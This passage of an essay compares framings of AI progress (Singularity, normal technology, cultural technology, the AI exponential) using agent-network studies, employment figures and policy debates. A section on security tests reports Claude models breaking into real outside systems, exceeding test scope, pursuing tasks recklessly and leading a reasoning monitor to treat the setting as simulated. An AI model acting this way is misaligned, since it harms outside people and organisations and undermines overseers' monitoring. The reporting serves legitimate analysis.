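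None of the six sensational topics that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. Crustafarianism came from an account that posted irregularly. Four accounts, probably part of a coordinated operation, wrote about a third of all comments. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports in one place that the irregular accounts came back first, and in another that the regular ones did, so the check provides little support for the method. Regular timing is also little evidence of who chose the content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics, and an agent can follow those files while posting on a regular schedule.

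Some activity clearly came from machines. Lewis found an account called Dominus that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No person types that fast, though a person may have chosen the agent's priorities.

Even if every account had been autonomous, Moltbook might not have been much of a society. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined whether agents changed through contact with each other. They found that agents mostly ignored votes on their posts and did not become more like the agents they talked to. No account stayed influential for long, and the agents had no common memory of who or what had mattered.

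A newcomer to a village soon learns its jokes and whom to avoid, but most agents on Moltbook seem to have learned nothing comparable. These studies cover only the site's first weeks, and agents with better memories might adapt more. Still, the studies are strong evidence against treating a network of agents as a collective mind merely because it is large.

### Colonies, brains and cities

Many living groups are more capable than their members. When honeybees need a new home, scouts inspect hollow trees and return to the swarm to dance. The better the site, the longer a scout dances, and the more bees go to look at it. Once about twenty or thirty scouts have gathered at one site, they start preparing the swarm to leave. The swarm usually chooses the best available site, although hardly any bee has compared all the sites.

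An agent network resembles a colony in some respects and a brain or a city in others:

| | Honeybee colony | Human brain | City | Agent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | Nearly complete, since workers rarely reproduce | Complete in practice, since the cells live or die together | Partial | Nearly complete or partial, depending on whom the agents work for |
| Communication | Dances, scents and touch | Electrical and chemical signals | Speech, writing and prices | Text and shared files, at machine speed |
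| Copying | Workers are related but do not inherit learning | A new cell does not inherit an old one's connections | People teach slowly and incompletely | Exact, including everything learned |
| Central control | None; the queen gives no orders | No single controlling cell | Partial, through government | Optional; an operator can appoint a lead agent |

Shared interests explain some of the results from agent teams. The agents competing for a computing budget each worked for a different person, so they needed rules or an authority, as residents of a city do. The silent agents in the clinic were more like ants, which coordinate partly by leaving scent trails for others to follow. But the sepsis teams had a common goal, as an ant colony does, and still failed. Natural selection has had tens of millions of years to remove colonies whose workers all leave the important job to someone else, while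 developers have had only a few years to work on agent teams.

Copying has no good counterpart in the other three columns, but it has a drawback. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when the work requires them to make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which each of nine agents could send a request to A, send one to B or wait. The group finished all its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The researchers gave the agents in each group either the same arbitrary number or nine different ones. For one model, the total number of requests to A hardly changed, at 160 with the same number and 158 with different ones. But the different numbers spread the choices better within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished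 all their jobs. Bees from the same hive differ in age, genes and experience, so a colony already has much of this variety.

The comparison with a city may also suggest too gentle a future. In 2007 the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that a city with twice the population of another tends to have about 2.4 times as many new patents. They showed that if growth benefits from size in this way, it is hyperbolic, like the 1960 population curve. Real cities never reach infinity because resources run short or a major innovation starts a new curve. Each such innovation has to come sooner than the last. Agent teams do not yet benefit from size like this, and in the experiments with a shared budget, larger teams did worse.

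### Sudden or incomprehensible change without a single mind

A plural intelligence could still arrive suddenly. Vinge suggested that people's artefacts as a whole might seem to have "suddenly awakened". Training a new model takes months, but an operator with enough chips can start a million copies of an existing one much faster. A group's organisation can also improve faster than its members do, as when three instructions made the clinic teams much more successful. If the same missing rule or piece of software was holding back many networks, it could spread to all of them in days. According to Ruan, Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents may become so cheap to deploy that general abilities emerge from the network before anyone has built safeguards.

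A system of many agents can change quickly, as has already happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as fast, while trading programs reacted to one another. No single agent controlled the process, and the programs were very simple by today's standards. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation.

Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of the system, which might slow it down. A court case or an election takes as long as the people in it need. But a network moves at human speed only where it has to wait for a person, and companies have a strong incentive to remove those delays.

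Their example of the Sumerian scribe also suggests that a plural intelligence could be hard to understand. If the scribe could not comprehend the system he worked in, people may not comprehend one with trillions of agents. Some understanding may still be possible, since economists can now explain a good deal about grain accounts, and agents, unlike brain cells, mostly communicate in words that people can read. But nobody could read everything that a trillion agents wrote, and the experiment in which models passed on a preference for owls through lists of numbers showed that text can carry information that its readers don't notice.

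An intelligence made up of many agents could satisfy Vinge's definition of the Singularity, including his milder claim that progress would become harder to understand. Evans and colleagues are right that rules for one giant machine would not cover dangers that arise between agents. They go too far in suggesting that such rules address something that may never exist, because a company could run a million copies of one model under one manager. That system would contain many agents but have a single set of weights and a single owner.

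The same problem affects their plan for governing AI. They want AI systems in different institutions to check each other, so that a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. If both ran on the same model, the auditor could easily have the same bias it was meant to detect.

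## Other descriptions of AI and how they compare

Evans and colleagues reject the picture of a single giant mind partly because they think it leads to the wrong rules. Other writers describe AI differently, and readers can judge each description by the same four criteria. Its claims should be true, and they should be specific enough to rule something out. "AI will change many things" fails the second test because it would stay true almost whatever happened. The description should also draw attention to what matters for the decisions people have to make, and its name alone should not mislead them. These criteria can conflict, since the easiest way to avoid error is to claim very little.

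### Normal technology

In the best-known alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, which they think tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species". They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

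The prediction depends on how inventions spread. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, illustrates the three stages with an example. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own delays, and a better model does not remove the later ones. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Adoption can be slow even when users are free to switch. Hardly any ChatGPT users were using "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, before OpenAI made the switch automatic.

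Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean predictable. They note that "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not happened by September 2025. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Some critics of AI also dislike the word "normal", including Watters in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk for a series on AI in education. A teacher who would rather keep AI out of the classroom may take the word to mean that someone else has already made that decision.

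Narayanan and Kapoor call their central thesis "almost tautological", and a thesis like that is hard to refute, but they also make two predictions that would be easier to prove wrong. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Calculating faster gives a computer an enormous advantage in chess, but they think good teams of forecasters with simple tools already get nearly all the accuracy that the available information allows.

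Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability does not depend only on biology. People can predict elections only because they have polls, statistics and training, which a time traveller from the savannah would lack. They are right that biology does not fix what people can do, but this does not show that people with tools are near the limit either. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors may be glad to give, though, so this is not quite a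 test of persuading people against their own interests.

Narayanan has also added an exception to the view. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that it would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. He still denies that any milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception makes the view more plausible, but by adding it he concedes the main point in dispute, since people who expect a Singularity expect this kind of discontinuity.

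### Cultural and social technology

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are a new way for people to use what others have learned, like writing, printing and libraries, and should not be thought of mainly as intelligent agents. They also compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense information from millions of people into a form that others can act on. For example, the price of wheat reflects harvests and demand around the world, so a baker can act on it while knowing little about either.

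On this view, cultural evolution offers better precedents for AI than the evolution of brains does. The view explains why a program with no personal experience of loss can write a passable letter of condolence. It also raises practical questions that people tend to overlook when they talk about superintelligence, such as who should pay the people whose writing the models learned from, and whether everyone's prose will become more alike.

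The cultural technology view explains less well what models do with the material they draw on. A library contains most of the number theory behind the Riemann proof, but it cannot combine that material into a proof. Farrell and colleagues could fairly answer that culture has always advanced by combining old ideas. But human mathematicians do this too, so the answer makes the line between a cultural technology and an intelligent agent much less clear. Evans also helped write the 2026 essay that predicts societies of trillions of agents. The two papers agree that intelligence is social, but Farrell and colleagues' advice not to think of models as agents has become harder to follow.

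### The AI exponential

Amodei describes AI by how fast it is improving. In the essay that uses the phrase "the AI exponential", he says that models could hardly write sensible code four years earlier and now write most of the code that the big AI companies use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him saying that if progress continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers in transformation, who consider it inevitable, from "weak" ones, who consider it likely. By that definition Amodei is a weak believer, even though his forecast is only a few years out.

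An exponential curve has no special point. If something doubles every year, the latest year always accounts for half of everything achieved so far, so people at any date will feel that the real change has just begun. The phrase therefore does not suggest a sudden break, but it also does not explain why one part of the curve should matter more than another, so Amodei has to add a separate threshold, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

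Alexander Chislenko had raised a problem with such curves in the 1998 discussion. He thought people pay most attention to trends that are about to peak, as they had with population growth, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computers. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people tend to do this, but thought computing power deserved special attention because it could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, while population growth could not. This is a good reply, but it depends on a causal claim that exponential growth alone does not establish.

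### Names proposed in 1998

Peter McCluskey, another participant, disliked the mathematical associations of "singularity". He thought the word encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a vertical jump rather than an S-shaped curve. He suggested replacing it with "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it avoided the idea of something "blowing up to infinity", but he noted its religious associations.

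Chislenko thought his term "Concept Horizon" suggested an observer, many points of entry, and a position people never quite reach. It suits the Riemann proof well, because number theorists may understand the proof years before anyone else does. However, the term does not predict whether minds greater than human ones will appear.

| Description | An outcome it rules out | What it draws attention to | How its name can mislead |
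|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity (Vinge's two points) | Superhuman minds arrive, but progress stays as easy to understand as before | How capable the new minds are | It suggests infinity and a single date |
| Normal technology | A breakthrough in a laboratory transforms the whole economy within months | How people and organisations use AI | It sounds as if little will happen |
| Cultural and social technology | A large language model becomes capable without learning from human culture | Who makes, owns and filters knowledge | It leaves out what agents do |
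| AI exponential | Abilities soon level off for many years | How fast AI improves and how slowly laws change | It suggests that the curve has to continue |
| Transcendence | Nothing definite | What might surpass humanity | It sounds religious |
| Concept Horizon | Nothing definite | Who is trying to predict | It sounds like a limit on thought itself |

### Whether the Singularity has begun

After Altman said in July 2026 that the Singularity had begun, Riemer and Peter replied that the term requires a machine to improve itself repeatedly and to exceed human intelligence, and that today's AI does neither. They point out that a language model's weights are fixed by the time anyone uses it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making it smarter would take another training run, which people would have to start. They also deny that intelligence has a single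 scale on which a machine could pass us.

This description credits Vinge with a stricter definition than his own, which requires greater-than-human intelligence but not a machine that improves itself. The point about fixed weights is correct but applies to a single model. AI could improve itself from one model to the next without any model changing while it runs, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics over generations.

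Those on the other side say this is roughly what is happening. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as calling self-improvement, in the broadest sense, "a present phenomenon". It also cites a report that Claude was writing 70–90% of the code used in developing Anthropic's future models. That share is weak evidence by itself, because the rest of the code may contain the hard decisions. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is much stronger evidence.

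*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) relies on events from a single week in November. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs that VP ≠ VNP. A historian used GPT-6 Astra to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. Bauschard calls the Riemann proof "claimed" and urges caution about several of the week's results. The two mathematical results still count against any claim that machines only approach human ability. They do not show that machines exceed people generally, and one week of results does not establish a growth rate.

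On this evidence, Riemer and Peter are right that people still start and direct the loop, since METR found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of training without them. But they are wrong to suggest that no loop exists. If this is Vinge's soft takeoff, it may well have begun, though general superhuman intelligence has not arrived. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two experts who agreed on the test for the singularity but disagreed on whether it has begun. Better measurement might help, and *Import AI 448* (Clark, 2026) describes fourteen proposed ways to measure how far AI is automating its own development.

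### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents, hidden what they did or pursued goals of their own. One model stopped when it realised that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the test from earlier points.

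Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which British government testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

Anyone who thinks AI is a normal technology would look first at the precautions around the model. That works quite well here, since Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Riemer and Peter blame the Hugging Face break-in on poor security at OpenAI. In July, Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had been wrong to rely on what they wrote. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)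 attributes the incidents to both weak security and the models' behaviour.

Two details are harder to fit into the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, yet these tests took place during development. They could answer that connecting a model to the internet counts as deployment, but then deployment can happen by accident. They also think that controlling AI whose aims nobody has verified "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But when Anthropic later ran an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning, it missed the worst of the incidents because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Engineers do not face this problem with boilers, which cannot produce arguments that mislead the systems monitoring them.

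The description of AI as a cultural technology fits these cases worst. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the model worked towards an objective and tried other methods when one failed, which printed books do not do. The description still helps explain where the behaviour came from, because people set the objective and the models learned their methods largely from human writing.

In June, Amodei wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" those from cyberattacks and biology. The first disclosures came the next month, so his description was more accurate about timing than its rivals. But newer models were not always more dangerous. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

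Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models kept to the evaluations they had been given. Some of them also misjudged where they were, which one would not expect of a vastly superior intelligence. These cases give little support to the idea that the Singularity will bring a superior mind that escapes for its own ends. They fit Vinge's milder claim about understanding somewhat better, since Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to decide how far to trust the models' own explanations and never found a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

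### Jobs

AI has had a modest effect on employment so far. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month, so this is well under 1% of all layoffs over that period. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs.

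Young people may be doing worse. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found no clear fall in the total number employed. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else is at least partly responsible.

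The normal-technology view fits these figures best, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted gradual effects even if abilities improved quickly. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told an audience of historians that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". However, a much faster change would also look slow in its early stages. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the only remaining disagreement is whether AI will come to do everything people can do, but better. If a model lacks a skill, a company can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings. This is plausible for many skills, but it does not show how quickly employers would reorganise their work around the new model, or whether customers would accept it.

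If AI is a cultural technology, we would expect it to change who gets paid for knowledge, but we can't estimate from that how many jobs will disappear. These figures therefore hardly test the idea.

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He could still be right, since that period runs until 2030, but with unemployment at 4.0% there is little sign of it yet. In a 2026 essay, he calls lasting job loss a "decent possibility" and proposes wage insurance and incentives for employers to keep staff. Those precautions would be sensible even if lasting job loss were fairly unlikely.

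Vinge named lasting technological unemployment as a symptom of the Singularity, and it has not appeared. In the same reply, he said that the best research organisations would no longer suffer a crippling shortage of scientists and engineers. METR's findings suggest that AI companies are moving in that direction. Both symptoms could eventually appear, but for now anyone who says the Singularity has begun has to explain why it is so much easier to see in laboratories than in the labour market. The obvious explanation is Narayanan and Kapoor's, that AI diffuses slowly.

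### How descriptions affect policy

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it "wins". In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy. Fisher and Severini describe how this could happen. People who believe that AI will transform everything have a strong reason to build it first, and their hurry then makes the belief look more reasonable.

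Whether there is a single winner affects how much risk a company should take. Suppose skipping a safety test raises a company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 60% but brings a 1% risk of ruin. If the winner takes everything, skipping the test raises the company's expected winnings by about a tenth of the prize, far more than the expected loss from the risk. If the runner-up earns 95% as much as the winner, the gain is only half a percent of the prize, which is less than the expected loss, so the company should run the test. The picture of one all-powerful mind makes people think the winner will take everything.

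Believers in the Singularity have seen this danger too. Vinge imagined two states that each thought the first superintelligence would bring final victory, so they spied on each other and took bigger risks as the end approached. He thought this might be "a real extinction event". The mistake is less in expecting superintelligence than in assuming that whoever builds it will control it and keep it to themselves. Describing AI in calmer terms would not end such contests, since countries raced to build battleships before 1914 without any theory of superintelligence.

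Riemer and Peter see a different problem, which is that talk of an "agent going rogue" blames the technology and excuses the company's engineering. This is a fair warning, but Anthropic's assessment also shows the danger of blaming only the engineering, because a company that fixed only its network settings would still have a reckless model.

Others worry that calm descriptions of AI waste time. Amodei says that most policymakers long saw AI as another consumer app or cryptocurrency, which made it hard to argue for anything but a hands-off approach. By June 2026, he feared that government action was at least a year behind the technology. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the calm view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence against the view, and people can have motives for believing in a Singularity too.

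To make the worry concrete, suppose a law takes three years to pass. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in that time. At the more recent rate of doubling every 3.5 months, it will grow more than a thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that task length does not measure AI's effect on society. They recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to react quickly to harms that nobody can foresee. But institutions cannot react quickly without warning, and forecasts of AI have been changing quickly too, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system.

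The camps are closer on practical measures than their vocabulary suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor have worked on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. Amodei, who expects AI to surpass nearly everyone soon, bases his main proposal on the regulation of aircraft, a normal technology that can kill people. Outside experts would test powerful models before release, and the government could block dangerous ones. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.
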